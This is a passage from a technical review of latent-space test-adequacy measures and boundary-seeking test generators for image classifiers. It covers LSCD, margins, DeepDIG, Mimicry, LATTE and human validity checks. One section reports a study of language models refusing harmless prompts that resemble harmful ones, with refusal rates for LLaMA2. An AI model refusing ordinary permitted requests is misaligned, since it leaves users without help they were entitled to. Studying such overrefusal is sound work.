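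These freedoms make it unsafe to compare LSCD between networks. On the ordinary test sets, it was 25.27 for handwritten digits, 6.14 for house numbers and 55.71 for traffic signs. Vekariya and colleagues attribute the differences partly to network complexity and the number of classes. But the digits and house numbers both have ten classes, and their values differ by a factor of four. The house-number and traffic-sign networks share a design but have 10 and 43 classes. If every logit varied by the same amount, the extra logits would multiply the distance by about √4.3, or 2.1. The actual ratio is 9.1, so most of the difference must come from the traffic-sign logits varying more.

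Mutants have the same problem because each is a separately trained network. A change in learning rate could enlarge the logits and raise LSCD even though the test set stays the same.

### Standardising, whitening and distances to rival classes

Testers can remove each unit's arbitrary scale by standardising, which divides each activation by its standard deviation over the training data. Whitening also removes correlations between activations, so distances stay the same under any reversible linear change to the layer. These distances equal Mahalanobis distances computed with the same covariance.

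Neither correction makes a large distance a sign of a nearby boundary. In the example, the training data have a standard deviation of 4.12 along the first axis. Suppose they also had a standard deviation of 1 along the second axis, with the centroids unchanged. After standardising, P would be 0.73 from the centroid of A and Q about 6.0, whether or not the first axis had been stretched. Q would still rank far above P, even though P is nearer the boundary. Standardising also magnifies directions in which the training data barely vary, and these may have nothing to do with the classes.

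*ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) compared standardised distance with confidence on a ResNet-18 that classified 92.92% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. Gogulapati computed the class centroids from 931 correctly classified images in a separate set, then measured each test image's distance from the centroid of its predicted class. Distance was worse than confidence at separating the network's 708 errors from its correct answers, with an AUC of 0.82 compared with 0.92. The study covers one network and one training run.

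A more promising correction compares an input's distance from its own class with its distance from a rival class. *Rescuing Discarded Boundary Samples in Semi-Supervised Learning* (2026) scales every latent vector to length 1, then divides its distance from the centroid of its true class by its distance from the nearest rival centroid. A ratio above 1 means the rival centroid is closer. This scaling removes the layer's overall scale but not the separate scales of its units.

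With ordinary distances, the ratio is 0.60 for P, 0.66 for Q and 1.67 for R. It puts the misclassified input first but still ranks Q slightly above P. Squared distances work better here. Subtracting the squared distance to the centroid of A from the squared distance to that of B, then dividing by twice the distance between the centroids, gives

- (25 − 9)/16 = 1 for P
- (85 − 37)/16 = 3 for Q
- (9 − 25)/16 = −1 for R.

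These values are the distances to the boundary, with a minus sign for the wrong side. The calculation is exact because the example's boundary lies midway between the centroids and at right angles to the line joining them. A trained network's boundary may not meet these conditions, and in the last hidden layer the network's weights give the margin directly.

Liu and Qin's detector also uses the boundary directly. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) describes its score as the average of an input's distances to the boundaries with the rival classes, divided by the input's distance from the mean of all the training data. With this mean at (5, 0), P scores 1/1 = 1 and Q scores 3/6.71 = 0.45, so the detector would treat Q as the more foreign input.

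The detector works because familiar inputs tend to lie further from the decision boundaries than foreign ones, especially among inputs equally far from the training mean. This is some of the better evidence linking foreign inputs with nearby boundaries, but it concerns margins adjusted for distance from the mean. Liu and Qin found that unadjusted margins grow with that distance, whereas using LSCD as a boundary measure requires them to shrink.

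Another option is to measure latent distance by its effect on the output. *The Latent Information Geometry of Jet Classification* (2026) studies a network that classifies sprays of particles from collisions. The Euclidean layout of its latent space, including the angles between boundaries, differed after every training run, but the geometry learned by the network stayed the same. In that geometry, a small latent shift counts as a longer distance near a boundary because it has a large effect on the classification.

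### Which layer to use

The decision boundary is curved in earlier layers, as *Pick the Largest Margin for Robust Detection of Splicing* (2024) explains for a detector of photographs with pasted-in parts. The direction to the nearest boundary can therefore differ between inputs, and the distance from a class centre is harder to interpret.

The logit layer avoids the curvature, but distance can mislead there in another way. Suppose the centroid of class A has logits of 10 for A and 0 for B. An input with logits of 20 and 0 is 10 units from the centroid and 14.1 from the boundary, so the network classifies it with extremely high confidence. Another input, with logits of 6 and 5, is only 6.4 units from the centroid and 0.7 from the boundary. The first input adds more to LSCD. Adding examples that the network classifies with unusually high confidence could therefore raise a test set's LSCD.

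For finding borderline inputs, the last hidden layer has the advantage of an exact margin. But with more than two classes, rescaling the units by different factors also changes this margin, because it changes the lengths of the weight differences by different factors. The gap between the top two logits doesn't change under this rescaling, but it ignores the lengths of the weight differences, so it ranks inputs by their latent margins only if those lengths are roughly equal.

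### From a latent margin to a change in the image

A tester usually cares about changes to the input, such as blur or a different camera angle, not movements in a latent space. The Lipschitz constant, L, relates the two. It is the largest factor by which the network can stretch the distance between two inputs on the way to the chosen layer. Suppose an image has a latent margin m. Any altered image less than m/L away has a latent vector less than m from the original one, so it can't have crossed the boundary. This gives

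input margin ≥ m / L.

If L is 10 and m is 2, no change to the input smaller than 0.2 can alter the predicted class. Doubling the scale of the whole layer doubles both m and L, so the guarantee stays the same.

The exact Lipschitz constant L of a deep network is very hard to compute, and simple upper limits are usually too loose to be useful. One such limit is the product of the most that each layer can stretch distances. For ten layers that can each stretch distances threefold, this limit is 3^10, or 59,049. A latent margin of 2 would then guarantee only that input changes smaller than about 0.00003 cannot cross the decision boundary.

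A small latent margin does not guarantee that the image is close to the decision boundary. The network may shrink the relevant differences so much that only a large change to the image would cross the boundary. There may also be no image whose latent vector is the nearest boundary point, or the only such image may be noise. Training a network to preserve distances helps with the first problem. If the distance between two latent vectors is always at least L₁ times the distance between their inputs, an image at that boundary point is at most m/L₁ away. This bound applies only if such an image exists, and the image may not resemble anything a camera would record.

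The Lipschitz limit doesn't even guarantee that the margins have the same order in both spaces. With L = 1, one image could be 1 unit from the boundary in image space and have a latent margin of 0.9, while another is 2 units away and has a latent margin of 0.1. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether a network preserves the order.

In *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024) tested this on 32 networks trained on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 using adversarial training, which includes images altered to fool the network. For each of 10,000 test images, they searched for the smallest change that would alter the predicted class, measuring a change by the largest alteration to any pixel value. They compared the size of this smallest change, called the input margin, with the gap between the top two logits.

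Kendall's correlation between the logit gap and the input margin ranged from 0.68 (84% of pairs in the right order) to 0.85 for 30 of the networks, but was only 0.28 and 0.43 for the other two. For those two, Ngnawé and colleagues trained a small extra network on 5,000 images to predict the input margin from the latent vector, which raised the correlations to 0.57 and 0.62. The latent vectors of these two networks therefore contained more information about the input margin than the logit gap did.

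Ngnawé and colleagues suggest that latent margins rank images in the same order as input margins when the network approximately preserves distances near an image, up to a constant factor, at least in the direction of the boundary. They also warn that neural collapse could destroy this order, since the latent vectors of a fully collapsed class would all have the same margin. They think the information about an image's input margin lies in how its latent vector deviates from the class mean.

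A point's distance to the boundary depends on the direction of its deviation from the centroid as well as the length. P deviates from the centroid of A by (3, 0) and Q by (1, 6). Subtracting the first coordinate of each deviation from 4 gives the correct distances to the boundary, 1 for P and 3 for Q. Ranking the points by the length of the deviation, 3 for P and 6.08 for Q, would wrongly put Q closer to the boundary.

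### Early searches for the boundary itself

Researchers had already tried to find the nearest boundary point without relying on latent distance. In *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks*, Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019) call a point on the boundary a flip point. To find the flip point closest to each image, they minimised the distance while requiring the two classes to have equal probabilities and no other class to have a higher one. Their network distinguished ships from planes in CIFAR-10, using 200 numbers that summarised each image.

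They compared the results with first-order margins, which estimate the distance to the boundary from the slope of the scores and which researchers had used to predict the generalisation gap. These estimates were too short by a factor of about 2 for images within 0.01 of the boundary, and by a factor of 20 or more for some images further away. The slope was more useful for choosing a direction to search. When they followed that direction to the boundary, the distance averaged 1.06 times the shortest one they had found. For 7% of the images, though, the path left the range of valid pixel values before it reached a boundary. They tested only one small network with an unusual smooth activation function, so the errors may be larger or smaller in other networks.

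DeepDIG, the method in *Characterizing the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, aims for boundary points that also resemble real images. It works in three stages:

1. An autoencoder, a network that reconstructs its input, alters an image of one class just enough for the classifier to assign it to a second class.
2. Another autoencoder alters the result until the classifier assigns it to the first class again.
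3. Bisection between the two altered images finds a point where the two class probabilities differ by less than 0.0001.

The two altered images are already close to the boundary, so bisection has little distance to cover. The baseline was bisection between ordinary training images, each paired either at random or with the image in the other class whose latent vector was nearest. A search failed if it reached a third class.

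| Network | DeepDIG | Random pairs | Nearest latent vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, MNIST | 98.7% | 79.3% | 86.5% |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 99.2% | 48.5% | 22.5% |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 70.6% | 12.1% | 13.6% |
| GoogleNet, CIFAR-10 | 73.7% | 14.0% | 38.5% |

Choosing neighbours in latent space was usually better than choosing at random, but for one MNIST network it was much worse. DSA also compares neighbouring training points of different classes, and these results suggest that the straight line between two such images may not lead to the boundary between their classes.

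The DeepDIG researchers then fitted a flat surface between the training images of each pair of classes in latent space. On a scale from 0 to 1, borderline images were on average 0.06 to 0.29 from this surface, whereas ordinary test images were 0.55 to 0.94 away. This difference is partly by construction, since images with equal probabilities for two classes must lie on the network's boundary between them in the last hidden layer. In two-dimensional projections, the borderline images also lay apart from the ordinary ones. That fits the guarantee that borderline inputs can't be near a well-placed class centre, but it doesn't show that distant inputs are borderline.

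### Boundaries close to ordinary photographs

Paiton and colleagues searched in many directions around each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten from each class, that their networks classified correctly. For each image, they looked for the shortest change that would alter the predicted class, then the shortest one at right angles to it, and continued until they had 50 mutually perpendicular directions. To check the space between these directions, they also drew 100 random directions within each subspace and used bisection to find the boundary along them.

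The next table shows how many of 100 images had changed class at each distance. It compares two ResNet-50 networks, one with ordinary training and one with adversarial training. A change of length 0.25, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, alters each value by about 1 of its 255 brightness steps.

| Length of change | Ordinary training, nearest direction | Ordinary training, tenth direction | Adversarial training, nearest direction | Adversarial training, tenth direction |
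|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46 | 12 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 98 | 89 | 12 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 28 | 4 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 19 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 81 |

With ordinary training, every image was within 0.5 of a boundary in at least ten perpendicular directions. The distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly as Paiton and colleagues added directions, and the boundary usually stayed close in the directions between them. People could see the changes only beyond the fiftieth direction for the ordinary network, and at about the twentieth for the adversarially trained one.

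The training method affected the boundaries much more than the architecture or test accuracy. WideResNet-70, a larger network, gave similar results to ResNet-50 when both were trained the same way. Adversarial training moved the boundaries further away and made them flatter, even though the adversarially trained ResNet-50 was less accurate on unaltered images (90.83% against 95.25%). Distance to the boundary in image space is therefore a poor guide to ordinary accuracy.

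The 50 directions are a small part of the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, and the researchers chose those in which the boundary was closest. They also left out random directions that reached a boundary only outside the valid range of pixel values, which made up as many as 60% of the random directions for the ordinary network. Boundaries were less accessible on MNIST, where the search found fewer than 30 directions for more than 95% of the digits. Results about closeness on CIFAR-10 therefore may not apply to MNIST, which researchers often use to test latent measures.

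### What closeness to a boundary can still single out

If nearly every photograph is close to a decision boundary in image space, closeness alone can't distinguish one input from another. Ngnawé and colleagues accept this for networks without adversarial training, where input margins may mean little because all the images are vulnerable. Paiton and colleagues also observed that the class across the nearest boundary may not resemble the original one.

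An input's distance to a boundary can still be informative when compared with other inputs' distances in the same network. *The Missing Margin* (2023) makes this comparison for training examples after corrupting some of them. On both MNIST and CIFAR-10, mislabelled examples tended to have significantly smaller margins than clean ones. A tester could therefore look for inputs that are unusually close to a boundary for that network, without treating any particular distance as dangerous.

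Supporters of latent measures can also argue that closeness to a boundary in latent space reflects a more meaningful kind of ambiguity. If an input change of length 0.25 alters the predicted class, it must move the latent vector at least as far as its latent margin, so the network must strongly amplify changes in that direction. Moving an object a few pixels can change the image far more but barely move the latent vector. A typical photograph of a cat could then be far from every boundary in latent space, even though a carefully chosen pattern of noise would change its predicted class. A handwritten 4 that looks like a 9 could be close to a boundary in both input space and latent space.

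*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) gives some support to this argument. Across 84 trained networks, the images whose predicted class changed under perturbation mostly had small output margins. How far the perturbation moved the logits was almost unrelated to the margin, and adding it to the margin improved error detection by only 0.003 in AUC. Output margins therefore indicate which predictions are unstable on ordinary images, but these results do not show that distance from a class centre does too.

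An unstable answer isn't necessarily wrong, either. P and R are both 1 unit from the boundary and have the same DSA, but the network classifies P correctly and R incorrectly.

### An experiment that could settle the question

Vekariya and colleagues compared LSCD with accuracy and mutation score, but not with distances to a boundary. A direct test would compute the centroid distance, the DSA and the exact latent margin of every test input, then compare how the three measures rank the inputs within each class. If distant inputs are borderline, inputs with higher distance scores should have smaller margins, including among correctly classified inputs. Researchers could then rescale individual units at random without changing any prediction. If this substantially changed a ranking, that ranking could not be a property of the network's behaviour. Both steps could use existing networks and test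 sets.

To test whether latent closeness reflects meaningful ambiguity, researchers would need several people to label each image independently, so that their disagreement could serve as a measure of ambiguity. They would also need to apply realistic changes, such as blur and different lighting, and record how large a change it takes to alter the predicted class. The tests should cover networks with ordinary training and networks with adversarial training, each trained several times. If latent margins predicted human disagreement and sensitivity to realistic changes better than confidence did, testers would have a good reason to search near latent boundaries. They would have no reason to use centroid distance in that search if it added nothing once the margin was known, though it might still help them find unfamiliar inputs.

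## Can realistic inputs be found for the untested regions?

An empty region of latent space is a fault in a test set only if inputs that the network will receive in use can fall into it. Some regions can't contain any image's latent vector. If a layer ends with ReLU, for example, its latent vectors have no negative coordinates. Other regions correspond only to images that no camera would take. A network that tells cats from trucks has a boundary between them, but nobody can photograph something halfway between a cat and a truck. To fill an empty region, a tester therefore needs an input that falls into it, evidence that the input is realistic, and a correct label for the input.

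There are four main ways to get such an input:

| Route | What the tester does | Realism | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selecting from a pool | Runs the network on unlabelled inputs and picks those that land in the region | As good as the pool | A person supplies it |
| Transforming | Blurs, shifts or otherwise alters a labelled input | Depends on the change | Usually assumed to stay the same |
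| Decoding | Chooses a latent point and uses a second network to turn it into an image | Often poor near boundaries | Assumed from the point's position |
| Searching a generator | Varies the settings of an image generator until the tested network's answer changes or becomes uncertain | Depends on the generator | Assumed from the starting image or requested class, unless people check |

A pool of real inputs is the safest source, but it may contain none from the untested region. The other methods can produce new inputs, as Vekariya and colleagues did by transforming existing images, but the tester then has to check separately that these inputs are realistic and correctly labelled.

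### Two spaces with the same name

When researchers who generate test images write "the latent space", they often mean the generator's, not that of the network under test. A common generator is the variational autoencoder (VAE), which has an encoder that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and a decoder that rebuilds the image from the list. Training also pushes these lists towards a standard normal distribution, so a list drawn at random from that distribution should decode to a plausible image. Another kind, the generative adversarial network (GAN), learns to turn random lists into images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones.

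Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2023), in *Input Distribution Coverage*, explain that labels largely determine what a classifier's latent space represents. Networks trained on the same car-camera images will represent them differently depending on whether they predict collisions, steering angles or pedestrians. A VAE trained without labels must keep the information it needs to rebuild each image, including features that a classifier would discard.

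A gap in one space may therefore not be a gap in the other. Two leaf images that differ only in background could be far apart in a VAE's latent space but have nearly the same latent vector in the classifier. The tester has to run the classifier on a generated image and check where its latent vector falls to find out whether the image fills a gap in the classifier's latent space. Two of the tools described below, Mimicry and LATTE, use only the classifier's outputs, so their results don't show whether the generated images fill such gaps.

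### Selecting prompts near a refusal boundary

Testers can also select from a pool of text. Language models sometimes refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as a request for a humorous but respectful picture of a politician. Pan, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs*, used latent vectors to find more of these requests:

1. A language model wrote harmful prompts in seven languages and rewrote them as harmless prompts that still sounded harmful. A moderation step removed any that remained harmful.
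2. For each language, the researchers collected 120 harmless prompts that several models commonly refused, along with a set of harmful prompts.
3. They computed the average latent vector of each set in the model under test, after reducing the number of dimensions. Subtracting the harmful average from the harmless one gave a direction, v, which they scaled to length 1.
4. They scored every other prompt by how closely the step from a harmful seed prompt to that prompt followed this direction.
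5. They kept the 100 highest-scoring prompts for each language and each of 12 categories of harm.

With z(x) for the reduced latent vector of prompt x and s for the harmful seed, the score is

(z(x) − z(s))·v / ‖z(x) − z(s)‖.

In English, the smallest LLaMA2 model refused 6.0% of the unselected pool and 61.3% of the selected prompts. The two larger LLaMA2 models each refused under 6% of the pool, but 33% and 36% of the selected prompts. The other five models also refused the selected prompts more often, but never more than 9% of them.

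Latent vectors can help testers find wrongful refusals, at least in LLaMA2, but the experiment doesn't show that they help by finding prompts near a boundary. The score is the cosine of an angle, so it ignores distance from the seed. If the seed is at (0, 0) and v points along the first axis, prompts at (1, 0) and (30, 0) both score 1. The selection also starts from prompts that models are known to refuse, so it may simply find similar ones. Pan and colleagues' evidence for nearness comes from two-dimensional plots, in which the selected prompts lie between the harmful and harmless clusters.

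The method was less successful in other languages. LLaMA2 models refused at most 16% of the selected prompts in Chinese, Italian, French and Japanese. The pool consisted of machine-written prompts, so the refusal rates don't measure how often the models would wrongly refuse real users.

### Decoding points from the tested network's latent space

Mani and colleagues tried to fill untested regions by shifting latent vectors in the last convolutional layer to create new points near class centroids or boundaries. They labelled these points by rule and turned them into images with a deconvolutional network, which reverses the layers of a classifier. When points near a boundary produced no meaningful images, the researchers measured accuracy directly in the latent space.

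For each network and image collection, they made test sets of four sizes and five mixtures of centroid and boundary points. When all the points were near boundaries, accuracy was about 9% to 11% on the ten-class collections, where random guessing would give 10%, and between 0% and 1.7% on CIFAR-100, where guessing would give 1%.

An accuracy of 10% is unlikely for valid borderline inputs. If the points lie on both sides of the boundary between their labelled class and one rival, the network should classify about half of them correctly. If they all lie just across the boundary, it should classify almost none correctly. Chance-level accuracy suggests that the network's predictions were unrelated to the labels. The network would also score 10% if it made the same prediction for every point, which could happen if the decoder produced similar blurs for all of them.

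The points near centroids are more revealing, because they should be easy. The table compares percentage accuracy on the ordinary test images and on these points.

| Images | LeNet, ordinary / near centroids | ResNet-20, ordinary / near centroids | VGG-19, ordinary / near centroids |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99 / 99 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 44 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 89 / 86 | 93 / 95 | 93 / 62 |
| SVHN | 90 / 27 | 96 / 22 | 97 / 51 |
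| CIFAR-10 | 71 / 10 | 92 / 10 | 91 / 14 |

Mani and colleagues conclude from the MNIST and Fashion-MNIST results that LeNet is more robust than VGG. They attribute the CIFAR-10 results to the poor quality of its small images, which they think made shifted points from different classes too similar. But ResNet classified 92% of the original images correctly, so image quality alone can't explain the 10% accuracy.

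The 10% accuracy is more likely to come from invalid test points. Points close enough to a centroid must share its class, so either the points were too far from the centroids, the network misclassified the centroids themselves, or decoding destroyed the information about class. None of these would show that the network is weak on real photographs. Researchers could test the decoder by decoding the latent vectors of ordinary test images without shifting them, then classifying the results. If accuracy fell to 10% on these images too, the decoder would be at fault.

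Mani and colleagues accept that some of their points may not correspond to any valid image, and that images from near the boundaries may confuse people. Their results are therefore weak evidence that the high accuracies on the standard test sets were misleading.

### Searching a generator

A generator that produces good images avoids some of these problems. *Generating Latent Space-Aware Test Cases for Neural Networks using Gradient-Based Search* uses a conditional VAE, whose decoder receives a class label along with the latent point. The method draws random latent points and moves each a limited distance in the direction that most increases the classifier's error. For one traffic-sign classifier, this raised the share of misclassified images from 7.8% to 75.9%. These figures are accurate only if the decoder drew the class it was given, because that class was treated as the correct label.

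Sampling further from the centre of the VAE's latent space produced more failures, even without a search. The failure rate was 8% when Speth and colleagues drew each coordinate from between −1 and 1, and 33% when they doubled the range. But they warn that remote points can decode to unrealistic images, so the decoder may have caused some of the extra failures. For CIFAR-100, the decoded images were too blurred to test a classifier.

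They also tested whether the search could find a known fault. They deliberately mislabelled signs with bright surroundings in the training data, trained a classifier on it, and grouped the classifier's failures by position in the VAE's latent space. One large group lay close to the region of the planted fault, while none of the normal classifier's groups did. At least some generated failures can therefore point to a real defect in training.

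### How Mimicry looks for a boundary

Mimicry, the tool in *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing*, aims for images that a classifier finds equally likely to belong to two classes. It uses StyleGAN, a GAN that converts its random list into several vectors for different stages of image synthesis. The early vectors mostly control shape and viewpoint, the middle ones texture and the last ones colour. The version in Mimicry is class-conditional, so the tester can request an image of a particular class. The search has five steps:

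1. Generate an image of the chosen class, such as a 5. If the classifier gets it wrong, generate another.
2. Find the class with the second-highest probability, such as 6, and generate an image of it.
3. Blend the two images' vectors at each stage, using κ·w₅ + (1 − κ)·w₆ with a separate weight κ for each stage.
4. Generate the blended image, classify it and compute the imbalance |p₁ − p₂| / (p₁ + p₂), where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the two classes.
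5. Use an evolutionary algorithm to adjust the weights, favouring low imbalance and combinations unlike earlier ones, for up to 15,000 classifications.

If the probabilities are 0.48 for class 5 and 0.44 for class 6, the imbalance is 0.04/0.92, or about 0.04. The rival class can change during the search if another class is closer. Because the weights are separate, a blend could keep the shape of a car but have the colours of a truck.

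Mimicry's developers tested it on a WideResNet classifier for each of five image collections, using only ten of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They compared it with Sinvad, which adds random changes in a VAE's latent space, and DeepJanus, which bends the outlines of shapes. Their "boundary distance" is the distance between the classifier's class probabilities and an ideal of 0.5 for each of the two classes and 0 for the rest. Mimicry came significantly closer to this ideal than the other tools in every comparison except with Sinvad on MNIST.

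An image is useless for testing its original class's boundary if that class is no longer among the classifier's top two. This happened to at most 7% of Mimicry's images in any collection, compared with 30% of Sinvad's on CIFAR-10 and 59% on ImageNet. But Mimicry is slower, taking 79 seconds to run 15,000 search steps on MNIST, compared with 3 seconds for Sinvad.

About 20 people per collection then looked at ten images from each tool and selected every class they recognised. The table gives the results for Mimicry.

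| Images | Recognised any class | Recognised the original class | Recognised the rival class |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97% | 46% | 42% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 94% | 42% | 28% |
| SVHN | 87% | 24% | 33% |
| CIFAR-10 | 80% | 47% | 9% |
| ImageNet, ten classes | 71% | 19% | 6% |

On MNIST, people split almost evenly between the two classes, as did the classifier's probabilities. These images really are ambiguous, so the classifier's uncertainty was arguably justified. On CIFAR-10, people recognised the original class about five times as often as the rival, which suggests that some of the classifier's uncertainty was a real weakness. On ImageNet, people rarely recognised either class, although they usually recognised something. They recognised one of the two classes slightly more often with Sinvad (31%) than with Mimicry (25%). Mimicry's developers suggest this is because Sinvad mostly blurs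 the original image, leaving enough detail for people to recognise it.

### Making the images more typical

Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, tried to make Mimicry's images more realistic with truncation, which pulls each StyleGAN vector w towards the average vector w̄:

w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄).

Setting ψ = 1 leaves the vector unchanged, and setting ψ = 0.6 moves it 40% of the way to the average. Lowering ψ makes the images more typical but less varied.

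For each setting, two people checked 25 images whose predicted class had changed. On MNIST, they accepted 11 without truncation (ψ = 1), 20 at ψ = 0.6 and 17 at ψ = 0.5. A standard measure of visual variety fell from 0.194 at ψ = 1 to 0.152 at ψ = 0.6. On CIFAR-10, the number accepted rose from 13 to 17, which could easily be chance. On Fashion-MNIST, they accepted 23 without truncation, which left little room for improvement.

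An adaptive version lowers ψ only until an image passes automatic checks. On MNIST, it needed 161 starting points to produce 15 accepted images, whereas a fixed ψ of 0.6 needed 455 to produce 20. It didn't help on CIFAR-10, where a fixed ψ of 0.5 produced more accepted images from fewer than half as many starting points.

Truncation makes test images valid by moving them towards typical ones, but testers use generators partly to reach regions that typical images don't cover. The human check was also lenient, because the annotators knew the source class and answered only whether the image was a valid example of it, so someone might accept the same ambiguous digit as both a 4 and a 9.

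### Moving towards images of other classes

*Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (Duan, Dwyer and Yang, 2026) presents LATTE, a method that generates test images without searching. LATTE encodes a starting image with a VQ-VAE, a kind of VAE that builds its latent representation from a fixed set of codes. It also encodes an image of another class, called an anchor, and moves the starting image's representation 30% of the way towards the anchor's. It then replaces the result with the nearest available codes and decodes it. Using many anchors gives many directions from the same starting image. Duan, Dwyer and Yang avoided moving more than halfway because images beyond that point increasingly resembled the anchor.

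In the main experiment, a failure is any change in the classifier's prediction. LATTE produced 2,875 failures for LeNet-5 on MNIST, compared with 2,314 for Mimicry and 298 for Sinvad. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the figures were 6,284, 5,429 and 815. LATTE was also about four times as fast as Mimicry. The counts are hard to convert into rates because the paper gives the budget both as 10,000 images in total and as 10,000 for each of 100 starting images. It also reports over 4,300 failures for LeNet-5 in another experiment with the same step size.

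Duan and colleagues don't treat every changed prediction as a definite error. They used DINOv2's latent space to measure how far each generated image had drifted from its starting image, and LATTE's images drifted less than those of the other tools. But a small average drift doesn't show that the correct label stayed the same, since a small change can alter what an image shows, as when closing two gaps turns a 3 into an 8. LATTE deliberately moves images towards other classes, so some changed predictions are probably correct.

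In a second experiment, an image counted as a failure if two classifiers, LeNet-4 and LeNet-5, labelled it differently. If the image has a single correct label, at least one of them must be wrong. They disagreed on 2,756 of 10,000 generated digits. Their error rates on ordinary MNIST test images were 0.96% and 1.33%, so they could disagree on at most 2.3% of those. Disagreement was therefore at least 12 times as common on the generated digits. The digits they disagreed on may be valid but harder, or they may be ambiguous, and we can't tell which without human labels.

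### Using a generator as a map

Dola and colleagues use a VAE to measure which combinations of features a test set contains. Their method, input distribution coverage, first removes test inputs that a separate detector classifies as out-of-distribution. It then encodes the rest, ignores latent dimensions that carry no information and divides each remaining dimension into intervals. Coverage is the share of possible combinations of intervals that appear in at least one test input.

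For example, suppose five dimensions represent an object's horizontal position, vertical position, size, rotation and shape, and the tester divides each into three intervals. There are ten pairs of dimensions, each with nine combinations of intervals, which makes 90 combinations in total. Each image covers ten, one for each pair. If a test set covers 63, its coverage is 70%. Counting only pairs or triples keeps the total manageable, since some image collections would have around 10⁸¹ combinations of all the dimensions at once.

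Some combinations are too unlikely to matter. Most of a high-dimensional normal distribution lies in a shell some distance from its centre, so the method leaves out combinations that don't intersect this shell. Testers choose how much of the distribution the shell should contain, such as 95% for an ordinary system or 99.999% for a critical one. The method counts the remaining combinations as feasible and measures the share of them that the test set covers. Nobody knows how to count feasible combinations in a classifier's own latent space, because its shape is unknown.

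Dola and colleagues found that test sets with higher coverage tended to contain more inputs that revealed faults. But the measure doesn't depend on the classifier, so a test set gets the same score for two classifiers trained on the same images, even if their boundaries differ. The filter may also reject inputs that the tester needs when conditions change. For example, a detector trained on leaves against grey card might reject photographs of leaves on soil.

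### How people and automatic validators judge validity

Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, call an input valid if a person can confidently give it one of the classifier's labels. An image of a digitally altered dog can therefore be valid without being realistic. Riccio and Tonella started with images of a 5 or a pizza and used five tools to generate images that a classifier no longer assigned to the original class. Two people assessed each image, and the researchers discarded any image whose assessors disagreed about its validity. The table gives the percentage of the remaining images that the assessors judged valid, then the percentage of those valid images to which they gave the original label.

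| Tool | MNIST | SVHN | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore (patches and lighting) | 81 / 92 | 77 / 79 | 90 / 94 |
| DLFuzz (slight noise) | 100 / 99 | 96 / 50 | 100 / 95 |
| Sinvad (generator) | 100 / 58 | 90 / 9 | 60 / 83 |
| Feature Perturbations (generator) | 99 / 54 | 81 / 46 | 100 / 100 |
| DeepJanus (outlines) | 100 / 93 | 61 / 9 | not applicable |

Valid images often had the wrong label. Sinvad's house numbers looked like house numbers to most people, but only 9% of the valid ones still looked like a 5, the label the tool expected. If both the classifier and people read one of the others as a 1, the tool had counted a correct answer as a failure.

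Riccio and Tonella also tested two automatic validators, DAIV and SelfOracle. Both use a VAE trained on the classifier's training images and reject any image that the VAE reconstructs poorly. DAIV sets its threshold by comparing training images with images from an unrelated collection, while SelfOracle sets it from an acceptable rate of false alarms.

On average, the validators agreed with people 78% of the time, which Riccio and Tonella consider a good match. But people judged 819 of the 914 remaining images valid, so a validator that accepted everything would have agreed with them 90% of the time. DAIV rejected 40 of the 95 invalid images, and SelfOracle rejected 29. Most of these were DeepJanus's house numbers, where both validators rejected practically every image, valid or not. Of the other 65 invalid images, DAIV rejected 10 and SelfOracle none.

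DeepXplore often lightened the black background of MNIST digits. People could still read most of these digits, but the validators rejected them because no training image had such a background. On ImageNet, the VAEs had learned so many small visual features that they could rebuild almost anything, so they accepted Sinvad images that people saw as meaningless patchworks. These validators measure similarity to the training images, so they are least reliable for the unfamiliar inputs that testers most want to check.

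### Images with no right answer

Human judgement also has limits near a boundary. Suppose 60% of people read a digit as a 3 and 40% as an 8. Two randomly chosen people will give it the same label 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), so a two-person check will often miss the ambiguity. Discarding the images they disagree on also makes the rest look less ambiguous than the full set.

Collecting more answers for each image solves part of this problem. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) describes an experiment in which people identified digits generated to make classifiers uncertain or disagree. After excluding 154 of the 400 participants for failing attention checks, the researchers had 116,715 answers for 19,943 images, about six per image. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs for Uncovering Human Perceptual Variability* (2025) applies the approach to facial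 expressions, with 66 people and about 13 answers per image. According to this paper, images sampled from a network's boundary are often noisy. It proposes that people differ in where they draw the boundary between expressions.

When several people label each image, a tester can compare the classifier's probabilities with the proportions of human answers. For the digit that 60% of people read as a 3, probabilities of 0.6 for 3 and 0.4 for 8 would be a good result. A probability of 0.99 for 8 would be overconfident, and an answer of 5 would be a clear error. Counting every 8 as a failure because the image started as a 3 would hide these differences.

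This works for digits and facial expressions if the aim is to match what people perceive, but not when the correct answer depends on a fact outside the image. Two plant pathologists who disagree about a photograph of a leaf can send the leaf to a laboratory, which may find one disease, both or neither. A generated image halfway between two diseases doesn't show a real leaf, so no test could determine its correct label.

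## Do latent scores of a test set say more than accuracy?

Testers who have the labels that LSCD requires can also compute accuracy, so LSCD has to provide information that accuracy doesn't. Vekariya and colleagues propose LSCD as a less compute-intensive substitute for mutation testing because LSCD and mutation scores rose and fell together in their experiment.

### Mutation testing

In ordinary software, mutation testing means planting small faults in copies of a program, called mutants, and counting how many mutants the tests expose. Tests that miss planted faults will probably miss real ones too.

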